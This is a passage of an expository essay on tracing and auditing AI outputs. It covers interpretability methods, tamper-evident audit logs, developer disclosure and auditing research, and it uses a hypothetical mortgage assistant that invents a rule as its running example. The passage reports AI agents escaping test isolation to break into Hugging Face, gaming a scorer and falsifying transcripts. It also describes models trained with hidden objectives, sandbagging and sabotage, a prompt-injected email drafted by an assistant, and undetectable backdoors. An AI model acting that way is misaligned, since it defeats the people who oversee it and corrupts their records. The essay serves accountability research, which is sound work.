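In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a simpler way to read intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for activity that makes the model more likely to write a given word, now or later. For each layer ℓ they compute:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(ℓ)

h(ℓ) stands for the model's activity at layer ℓ, and h(final) for its activity at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much the final activity would change if the earlier activity changed slightly. The researchers average this derivative over 1,000 texts to separate the words that a pattern generally promotes from its effect in one particular sentence. They then multiply the activity on a new prompt by the average, J(ℓ), and convert the result into a ranking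 of words in the usual way. They call this method the Jacobian lens.

When the model was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 questions with an unstated middle step, choosing the replacements at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the new middle step in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

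This is better evidence of how widely such tracing works than a handful of selected graphs, though the questions were short and had a known middle step. Even on these questions, between 30 and 46 per cent of the swaps failed. One likely reason is that the lens has patterns only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to express.

The patterns the lens reads account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. Much of the rest handles routine work such as grammar. The researchers showed this by giving Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replacing the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

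The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during both tasks, but the model relied on it only for the question about authors. A concept can therefore be active without contributing to the output, just as a document can be cited without being used. An investigator has to intervene on the concept to find out whether it contributed. The lens might also show nothing useful about rule 7.4. If the model produced the number as a routine continuation of official-sounding text, it may not have used the patterns the lens can read.

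### When several explanations fit

The autoencoders and transcoders that researchers use to read models are neural networks too. Gradient descent trains them from random starting values, and nobody specifies their features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested whether the starting values matter. Paulo and Belrose trained several autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, then matched the most similar features across them.

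When two autoencoders were trained on the language model Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, only 30 per cent of the roughly 131,000 features in one had a close match in the other. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per autoencoder, the figure was 42 per cent. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear, accurate descriptions, so they were not all noise. An investigator who used a different seed could therefore get a different, equally readable set of features.

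Features varied less from seed to seed in an older type of autoencoder. Longer training also reduced the variation, but larger catalogues increased it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a catalogue of features is a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses, and Kelly adopts this view. Paulo and Belrose did not test cross-layer transcoders, so it is unclear how much attribution graphs vary from seed to seed.

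Two catalogues can reproduce the same activity exactly but explain it differently. Suppose the activity behind rule 7.4 is the pair of numbers (1, 1). One catalogue has a feature (1, 0) labelled "lending" and another (0, 1) labelled "numbered rule", which add up to (1, 1). A second catalogue has a single feature (1, 1) labelled "numbered lending rule". Under the first catalogue, the model combined two general ideas, while under the second it used one specific association.

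Circuits have the same problem. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation of how the networks computed simple logical functions. They found that several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Nobody could list every candidate explanation for a commercial model, but a larger network seems likely to have more of them.

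If two explanations fit every number the model computed, tracing faces a more serious problem than cost. A court can order someone to pay for an expensive explanation, and cheaper methods may arrive later. But more computing power would only let each side's expert draw a more detailed graph, without settling which explanation is true. The limitation would remain even with a complete record and an ideal reader, so it would be structural for anyone who demands the single true explanation.

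How much this matters depends on whether the explanations predict different experimental results. If they do, the investigator can run the experiment to choose between them. In the Dallas case, one researcher might reproduce "Austin" using only the route through Texas, and another using only the direct link. Disabling each route in turn would show whether either was enough by itself. If two explanations predict the same result for every possible experiment, they may describe one mechanism in different words, as miles and kilometres describe one distance.

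But even a difference in wording can affect who gets the blame. The bank's expert might describe the model's activity as a single feature for numbered lending rules and argue that the developer should have found and removed it. The developer's expert might describe the same activity as two features, one for lending and one for numbering, each harmless by itself. Both could be right about the computation, and the court would still have to decide whether the developer had overlooked a defect.

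The results of interventions are harder to dispute. Replacing one pattern of activity with another changed "Austin" to "Sacramento", and anyone with the same model and the same two patterns could repeat this, even if they labelled the patterns differently. The investigator's report would be easier to defend if she told the court which changes made rule 7.4 disappear than if she offered one story about why the model wrote it.

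### Emergence and the formation of circuits

People often say that a model's abilities are emergent, which can mean that nobody specified them or that they cannot be explained from the parts. Kelly means the first, and researchers can still read abilities that nobody specified, as the Texas step shows. The second claim is stronger and needs a separate argument, which Cheng offers. He argues that if readable rules could describe everything a language model does, they would amount to an expert system, a program of if–then rules like those researchers built in the 1980s. Expert systems have turned out to be much weaker than language models, so he concludes that no such set of rules can exist.

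The argument generalizes too quickly from the expert systems people built to every possible set of rules. Those systems contained rules that experts could state in interviews. Rules extracted from a trained model would be different, and by assumption would do whatever the model does. Cheng may still be right that nobody could read them all, if only because there would be so many. But the investigator needs to explain only one output, and Cheng accepts that explanations of particular mechanisms are valuable.

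Researchers can also study how a structure forms. The classic example is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. As Kelly recounts, induction heads appear during a short period early in training, when the model also becomes much better at using information from earlier in the text. This ability improved when researchers strengthened the heads and declined when they suppressed them. Nobody planned these structures, but someone with saved checkpoints could investigate what caused one by finding the stretch of training in which it appeared and repeating that stretch with different data.

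Structures that form in post-training are easier to connect to particular data, because post-training uses much less data than pre-training. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Haiku for harmful requests in general, which combine features for many specific kinds of harm. The general features are active mainly in conversations between a user and an assistant, the format of the fine-tuning data. The researchers infer from this that the features formed during fine-tuning, though they did not observe them forming.

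Gurnee and colleagues have more direct evidence from an experiment in which they tried to put certain concepts into Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted records of tasks partway through and added a question asking the model to reflect on its conduct, followed by a reply based on ethical principles. They then trained the model only on the replies. In later tests, nobody asked it to reflect.

In one test, the model had to summarise the progress of an agent that had faked a software bug. Another language model graded the summaries for dishonesty from 0 to 1. The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, and the Jacobian lens showed that words such as "honestly" and "ethical" were active more often afterwards. When the researchers removed the patterns for 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22. Removing them from the untrained model made no difference. In a second test, on role-plays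 with a hidden instruction to deceive, the training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing the patterns raised it only to 0.23, so some of the improvement must have had another source.

The first test in particular links chosen training data to internal activity, and that activity to behaviour. It also involved something closer to a decision about the model's internal organisation than ordinary training does. The researchers decided that concepts of honesty should be active in these situations, wrote training data to make this happen, and checked that it had worked. They did not choose which parameters would change, but the content of this small part of the model does reflect their decision.

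### Models trained to be readable

The research described so far tries to interpret models after developers have trained them for performance. In 2025 OpenAI researchers instead trained small transformers to be easier to interpret, by forcing most of their parameters to be zero. Each neuron in these weight-sparse models connects to only a few others, which leaves far fewer paths to follow. For several simple tasks, the researchers isolated small circuits whose parts often matched recognisable concepts.

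These models were also trained with gradient descent, so they are evidence that gradient descent alone does not make networks unreadable. This fits Søgaard's view that size is the main cause. But making a model sparser reduced its capability. Larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero parameters, far fewer than the 7 billion parameters in the smaller Olmo 3 model. Whether anyone can build a readable model that is good enough to advise on mortgages is an open question.

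A developer that could read a model's circuits before release would be accountable for any faulty ones it knowingly left in, just as the bank's officer would be accountable for failures that showed up in testing.

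## What documentation and audit trails can reconstruct

Reading a model's circuits requires specialist skills and access to its parameters, so most investigations will start with what the developer and the bank wrote down at the time.

Some of these records describe a system. A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose, its contents and how to use it. A model card gives a trained model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses, and a system card covers a whole product, including its safeguards. Ojewale and colleagues call such documents snapshots, because people usually compile them by hand for a particular release. If the bank changes the mortgage assistant's instructions in April, a model card from March no longer describes what customers are using.

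An audit trail consists of dated entries that programs and people add as events happen. Engineers already use software that logs the settings, data and scores of each training run, but it often doesn't record who approved a change and why. Ojewale and colleagues propose keeping both kinds of information in one log.

### What goes into the log

| Stage | Technical entries | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
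| Pretraining | Sources and licences of the data, filtering rules, training settings, test results | Approval to start training, exceptions for particular sources, terms of release |
| Choice of a base model | Exact version, where it came from, limits on its use | Intended and excluded uses, the team responsible |
| Adaptation | Fine-tuning data and settings; versions of prompts, search indexes and tools; test results | Approval of the data, approval for release and any conditions |
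| Deployment | Which version went live, when and for whom; instructions, sampling settings and safeguards | The decision to go live, limits such as a pilot, who may change the system |
| Operation | Usage, triggered safeguards, incidents | Who investigated, what they decided, the reason for each update |

People record each decision as an approval, a risk waiver or an attestation. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a release. A risk waiver lets someone depart from a standard control under stated conditions. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that a licence covers the training data. Each entry records who was responsible, the reason, and which model, dataset or deployment it concerns. Each model, dataset and deployment keeps the same name throughout the log, so an investigator can find every entry about one deployment and put them in order.

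The log is append-only, so people can add entries but not change old ones. To make tampering detectable, each entry contains a hash, or digest, computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash:

hash(n) = H(entry(n), hash(n−1))

Here n is the entry's position in the log and H is SHA-256, a standard function for computing hashes. A much weaker rule shows the idea. Suppose each entry is a number, and its hash is that number plus twice the previous hash, keeping only the last two digits. Entries of 12, 45 and 35 then have the hashes 12, 69 and 73. If someone changes the second entry to 46, the hashes should be 12, 70 and 75, so the second and third recorded hashes no longer match.

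Someone who controls the whole log could still alter an entry and recompute every later hash, or delete the last few entries, and the chain would pass the check. To detect this, an auditor needs a copy of an earlier hash that the log's owner can't alter. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and outside timestamping services for stronger protection. The bank would need such protection because it keeps the log and is a party to the dispute. Even then, the chain can't show that an entry was true when written, or that the log is complete.

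Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library to show that the design is practical. Developers attach it to a training script with a few lines of code and add a request-logging component to the server, while compliance staff record approvals with a separate command. The library covers only part of the design, and the paper reports no trial in a working organisation. The work is therefore good evidence that the software is easy to add, but it does not show whether staff would record their reasons honestly or whether auditors would find the log useful. A busy service could produce millions of entries, so auditors would need tools to summarise them.

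### The mortgage complaint with a log

Suppose the bank had kept such a log and it contained these entries.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 2 February | The risk committee approves the base model and the fine-tuning data |
| 20 February | The assistant answers 300 test questions without inventing a rule |
| 1 March | An officer approves the assistant for mortgage guidance, citing the test |
| 3 March | The assistant goes live for all online customers |
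| 14 April | A product manager adds an instruction to support every recommendation with a rule. A waiver lets her postpone new tests for 30 days |
| 6 May | The customer asks which mortgage would suit him |

The investigator could learn from this in an afternoon that the officer approved the assistant before it had the instruction, and that the February test covered that earlier version. The product manager changed the assistant, and someone allowed her to do it without testing. The investigator can ask her and whoever allowed it for their reasons.

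| Question | What the log gives her | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which system wrote the advice? | The version, instructions and sampling settings in use on 6 May | The conversation itself, if the log holds only a hash of it |
| Who allowed it? | The officer, the product manager and whoever signed the waiver, with their stated reasons | Whether the officer read the test results before approving |
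| What did the tests cover? | The assistant before the April change | How often the changed assistant invented rules |
| Which training texts led to rule 7.4? | The fine-tuning dataset, and whatever the base model's developer disclosed | The influence of any particular text |
| Why did the model invent a rule? | The instruction came before the invented rule | Whether the instruction caused it, and how |
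| Was the advice sound? | Very little | Whether the lending code and the customer's accounts supported it |

The conversation is missing because of a choice about privacy. By default, Ojewale and colleagues' library can store hashes of requests and answers instead of the text, with a pointer to fuller records that fewer people may open. If the customer kept an exact copy, the investigator can check that its hash matches the stored one. If nobody kept the text, she can't recover it from the hash. The bank therefore has to decide what to keep before anyone complains.

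The bank could have filled one of the other gaps by retesting the assistant in April and logging the results, which would have shown how often it invented rules. But more log entries of this kind would not explain how the model arrived at the number 7.4.

### From tracing a release to justifying it

Nothing in a log by itself stops the bank from relying on an old test to justify a changed assistant. Azarang argues that this is where traceability falls short, and proposes four conditions that a release should meet:

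- The software that goes live is the software the organisation evaluated.
- The rest of the configuration, such as the model version, instructions and tools, is also the one it evaluated.
- The evidence came from that configuration and not an earlier one.
- Someone entitled to approve the release did so, and the approval covers that configuration and came in the right order relative to the evidence.

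In the example, the April change meets the software condition because nobody altered the code, but it fails the configuration and evidence conditions. The officer's approval does not cover the new instruction, so the bank would have to argue that the waiver covers it. A program could have compared hashes of the tested and new configurations and blocked the change until someone repeated the test.

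To find out whether companies' usual tools keep the records such a program would need, Azarang surveyed the documentation of 20 platforms that release ordinary software and 27 that run models and agents. He found none that records a hash of the full configuration by default. Sixteen of the 27 AI platforms give the configuration a version number, but the number may not identify everything that affects the answers. On one platform, for example, a team can change which model serves requests without creating a new deployment. Recorded approvals are also less common on the AI platforms, where they seem most needed. Eight of the 27 record approvals by default, compared with 13 of the 20 software platforms.

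The survey relied on documentation, which may not match what a platform does, and AI models did the grading under one author's supervision. But a second round of grading, done without access to the first round's results, also found no platform that recorded a full hash by default, so the finding seems reliable enough to act on.

Azarang calls the shortfall structural, but he says his finding will no longer hold once a major platform changes its defaults. The shortfall is contingent by the complete-record test. The design from Ojewale and colleagues could already support a similar check, since they suggest that rules for high-risk systems might require approval before any deployment. Traceability and justification are therefore closer than Azarang's argument suggests. An organisation with a good log mainly needs to decide what evidence a release requires and enforce that requirement.

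*The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) argues that observing a system produces "data, not oversight" until someone writes down what the system may and may not do in a form that a program can check. In its hypothetical example, an assistant at a financial firm summarises a news story containing a planted instruction and drafts an email telling a client to wire money. The logs show the assistant's reasoning clearly, but no program stopped the email because nobody had written a rule that news could inform a summary but not lead to a recommendation.

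The bank could easily program a rule that every citation must match the lending code, but a rule that every loan must suit the customer would be much harder to program. Neither rule would catch a failure that nobody had foreseen. Azarang's conditions also apply to the release as a whole, so an assistant that met all of them could still have cited rule 7.4.

### How much developers disclose

The bank can log its own decisions, but for the base model it depends on what the developer publishes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on such disclosure using 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern the resources behind a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored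 each indicator separately and agreed in 89 per cent of cases. The companies could respond before the scores became final.

The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data and computing power. On the 34 indicators for resources, the average was 9.2, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored 3 or less. These indicators matter most to someone tracing an output to its training data.

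The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before it fell. The fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made some of the others stricter. But there are other signs of a retreat. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team's summary of the results, 30 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 per cent the year before.

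A low score does not show whether a company is withholding a fact or never had it, but in some cases the company clearly has the information. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others scored nothing for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, and a company must know the size of its own model. IBM earned all 34 points for resources, so the index does not require information that no developer could have. Companies could supply most of the missing information if they chose to collect and publish it.

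In other cases someone else has the information. A developer that rents its computers may have to ask the cloud provider how much energy a training run used. The index gives credit to developers that say they lack such a fact and name the company that has it, so an investigator at least knows whom to ask.

None of the 13 companies adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the questions used to test its model. Some may never have measured the overlap, but a developer that kept both sets of text still can. However, no company can look up in its records why its model developed one feature and not another.

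For the index, developers report their five largest sources by volume for each way of acquiring data, so even a perfect score would leave the investigator with a limited account. She might learn that the developer used a collection of web pages, but not whether that collection included a forum post about numbered lending rules.

### What logs showed about the Hugging Face break-in

Investigators of a July 2026 incident had far more to work with than published documents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their safeguards for the tests. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs, escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research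 model similar in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol.

At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

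These records showed that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on a shared board, starting on 8 July. The attack began on 11 July, and about 700 of the agents took part. The investigators could also follow how agents divided up work and passed on assignments. No one at OpenAI had arranged for this, so a log of human decisions alone would not have included it.

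The investigators were more cautious about motives, concluding that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not by a wish to steal the answers. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. The agents wrote that the scorer would check how they had obtained their results, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up such a check. The written reasoning was thus useful evidence of what the agents were acting on, even where it was wrong about the test.

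The data left out a small part of the agents' communication. The investigators had to reconstruct the times of events and could not say why so many runs stopped early on 12 July. They first thought a term in the messages referred to a project stage, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. There was also too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable. A complete log would have filled the gaps in the data but made the reading harder.

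Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, though every case they saw was small in scale. Chaining hashes would not solve this problem if the text was already false when it was logged. A system that can affect its own records needs a separate logger that it cannot access.

OpenAI's control over the inquiry also limited it. The investigators spent six days at the company, which set the dates they could examine and could redact anything not already public. They report that, except where they say otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their editing decisions, though they stand by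 their conclusions.

The inquiry did not cover the earlier training in which the behaviour may have developed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the break-in, but this does not yet identify the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it, and accepts that this could take weeks or months.

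The incident fits both sides of the dispute between Kelly and Kroll. Nobody decided that the agents should attack Hugging Face, so even perfect records could not identify anyone who did, but people did decide to run the tests with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The outside investigators did not check that claim, but if it is true, OpenAI owes an explanation of why its research systems lacked those safeguards.

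### Written reasoning as a record of reasons

The investigators could discuss motives because many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. These steps influence the answer, but so does internal activity that never appears in the text. A chain of thought is therefore a partial record, and researchers have tried to measure what it leaves out.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably made the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. An investigator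 who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed what changed the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions without hints. Researchers asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then separately asked the reverse. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The contradiction rate ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. The same Claude model did badly on the test with hints, so a low contradiction rate does not mean a model's reasoning is complete. Developers have since replaced all these models, and results for newer ones may differ.

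Explanations that a model gives afterwards are even weaker evidence of how it produced an output. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but their attribution graph showed a different method. The model had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add.

Developers now treat written reasoning as useful but incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, recommended monitoring it for signs of misbehaviour. The paper warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that changes in training could make the reasoning less informative. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI planned more of this monitoring to help prevent another.

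A monitor has an easier task than the mortgage investigator. It can catch a harmful plan if the model writes down enough of it for someone to notice, and a plan with many steps is hard to carry out without writing some of them down. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. By contrast, a model can make up a rule number in a few tokens without first writing anything about it.

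If the bank had kept the assistant's reasoning, and it included a remark that the assistant did not know the rule but had to cite one, the investigator would have a strong lead. If the reasoning contained only the claim that rule 7.4 applied, she would learn almost nothing. If it never mentioned the instruction to cite a rule, she could not conclude that the instruction had no effect. To find out, she would have to rerun the conversation without the instruction.

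## What audits of the model itself can find

Rerunning the conversation without the instruction would be a small audit. An audit is an examination of a system or its developer by someone assigned to reach a finding. Even if records preserve only decisions, as Kelly assumes, an auditor could ask the mortgage assistant new questions and discover facts that nobody wrote down, such as how often it invents rules and which conversations lead it to do so.

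### What auditors examine and what they can see

*Auditing large language models* (2023) proposes audits at three levels and argues that they give effective assurance only when people coordinate them.

| Level | What the auditor examines | A question about the mortgage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The procedures of the organisation responsible | Who may change the assistant, and what must they test first? |
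| Model | The trained model, apart from any one product | How readily does the base model invent sources? |
| Application | The finished product in the setting where people use it | How often does the assistant invent rules for self-employed customers? |

Governance audits examine processes, so they can rely heavily on an audit trail. The other two examine performance.

What auditors can find also depends on what they are allowed to see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. The main three are listed below.

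| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | Answers to any question she asks | Run test questions and try to provoke bad answers |
| Internals ("white-box") | The parameters and internal activity, and permission to fine-tune | Trace mechanisms, search for failures more efficiently, and bring out dormant abilities by further training |
| Data and documents ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, methods and the developer's own test results | Trace a problem to a dataset or a developer's decision, and aim her tests better |

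*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor needs at least access to outputs, because the answers she gets show how the system behaves in practice. That is true for the questions she asks, but she can ask only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. If a certain kind of question makes the system give dangerous advice, and one in 100,000 customers asks it, then 10,000 randomly chosen questions have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one.

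Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who sees only outputs also cannot tell which part of a product is responsible for them. If the bank installed a filter that blocked invented rules, the auditor could not tell whether the model had stopped inventing them.

Developers often resist giving auditors more access because they fear that their models will leak. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on a model without letting them copy its parameters. The lack of access could therefore be remedied.

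### A model with a hidden objective

Auditors of an ordinary model cannot easily tell what they have missed, because nobody has a full list of what there is to find. Researchers get around this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people to look for it without telling them what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the best-known test of this kind.

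*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during post-training. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it does not belong. They then used example answers and reinforcement learning to make the model act on these biases and hide its objective. According to one of the invented biases, reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to flaws in the training, so hiding the objective was also a way of pursuing it.

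Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective. Some clues were available from outputs alone. Information about the biases appeared in 1.2 per cent of outputs when researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and in 11.4 per cent when they had it continue a description of an assistant behaving strangely.

Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that tools for inspecting the model's internals and for searching its training data by meaning were key to solving it. Even the inspection of internals in the original experiment drew on the training data, because Marks and colleagues had trained their sparse autoencoder partly on the invented documents.

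This makes the experiment strong evidence for giving auditors the training data, but the benefit would probably be smaller in most real cases. The researchers planted the objective using documents that spelled it out, so a search could find a description of it. If the mortgage assistant tends to invent rules, its training data are unlikely to include a document that describes this tendency. An auditor would have to infer the tendency from many examples of people citing rules.

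Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the training on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, using a simpler method instead of reinforcement learning. They left five of the biases out of the later training. The model still exploited those five, although it had been trained only on text about them and not on example answers that exploited them. An auditor who had identified the model's general objective could have predicted this, but one who knew only the training examples would not have.

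After the team trained the replica to resist questioning, both of the tricks that had produced clues from the original model almost always failed. A sparse autoencoder still found a feature that was active when the replica added unnecessary decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. The same feature was active on the invented documents, which suggests that the replica had connected these habits to what it had read about reward models. But the feature also responded to chemistry terms. The researchers did not ask any auditors to investigate the replica, so they do not know whether someone who did not already know the answer would have recognised what the feature meant.

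*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a newer method that needs neither the training data nor an autoencoder. It lists the tokens whose scores changed most between a model and its fine-tuned version. For a model with the planted biases, the list included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that appears in one of the biases) and "AI", the subject all the biases share. Such a list can show an auditor where to look, but she would still have to work out what the model does with chocolate. She would also need the earlier version of the model, which the bank may not have.

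### How often automated auditors succeed

One experiment with four teams cannot show which tools work best. People cannot repeat a test once they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In the agent experiment, a single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions, and agents tended to fixate on their early guesses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

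Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 56 models in *AuditBench*, using different training methods to plant each of 14 behaviours in four models. One behaviour, inventing citations on AI safety when a user asks for sources, closely resembles the invention of rule 7.4. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses after each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, which is a generous standard.

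With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by having a second AI model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or changed the audited model's internals raised the success rate on some models and lowered it on others. For example, the agent found one model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with conversation alone, in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 when it had the varied openings.

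These results seem to contradict both Casper and colleagues, who argue that access to internals allows much closer scrutiny, and the earlier experiment, in which such tools were key. The conflict is partly explained by how poorly the agent used the evidence. *AuditBench* reports that the tools often produced relevant evidence that the agent ignored or misread. In a model trained to cheat on programming tests, for example, the autoencoder picked out features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might have used the same evidence better. The results therefore show which tools helped this agent, but they are weaker evidence of how much the internals could reveal.

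How researchers had planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more effectively not to confess. An auditor who judged the agent's reliability by the easiest group would be far too confident that a model in the hardest group had no hidden behaviour when the agent found none.

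Anthropic has also tested the audit it performs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher working with an automated agent had two hours to classify five models, three of which the team had trained to sabotage the company's work. He classified all five correctly, but the agent's own report identified only one of the saboteurs. The agent had produced clear evidence against the other two, but this was lost when a program averaged and summarised about 2,100 test conversations. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

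In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors tried to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. They classified only one correctly, then two after getting more tools, and their mistakes included false alarms. The test was easy in one important respect, because the underperforming models had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

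### Planted and naturally arising behaviour

All these success rates are for behaviour that researchers planted, usually by brief fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues warn in *AuditBench* that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, so planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that develops gradually throughout training. But the researchers also trained their models not to confess, whereas a model that has merely picked up a bad habit may not hide it. An auditor who asked the mortgage assistant the right question, for instance, would probably see it invent a rule.

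Audits can find behaviour that nobody planted. An automated agent that Anthropic used to examine Claude 4 found that some conversations drifted into a state the company calls "spiritual bliss". Nobody had told the agent to look for this. In a separate test, the same agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. Auditors can't calculate a similar success rate for unplanted behaviours, because they have no complete list of the ones in Claude 4.

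Automated audits also lack realism, according to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026). When an AI auditor invents a situation, it may include inconsistencies that reveal the test, and the audited model may then behave differently than it would with a customer. The paper's remedy is to start from a real conversation and let the model continue it. The bank could do this with its own logs, which would make the audit a better guide to how the assistant treats customers, but it would need customers' permission or a way to remove personal details.

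### When no efficient examiner can find the behaviour

Some behaviour could escape even an auditor with every tool and all the training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain models under certain assumptions. In the paper's example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a loan classifier, a program that approves or rejects applications. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key to it. With the key, it can work out how to change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants. On ordinary applications, the classifier works as well as one without a backdoor.

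Call the honestly trained classifier h and the one with the backdoor h′. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D satisfies this condition:

P(D flags h′) − P(D flags h) ≈ 0

P is the probability that the test raises an alarm, and the difference in P between classifiers with and without backdoors must be too small to be useful. A test that flagged 99 per cent of classifiers with backdoors would therefore also flag about 99 per cent of those without them. "Efficient" means that the running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem, which covers any test that someone could run in practice on a large enough model.

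The result comes in two strengths, depending on what the examiner can see.

| | Examiner who sees only outputs | Examiner who sees everything about the finished classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What the examiner has | Answers to any questions | The parameters, the training data and the random numbers used in training |
| Classifiers covered | Any | Two fairly simple types |
| What the proof assumes | That secure digital signatures exist | That certain other mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently |

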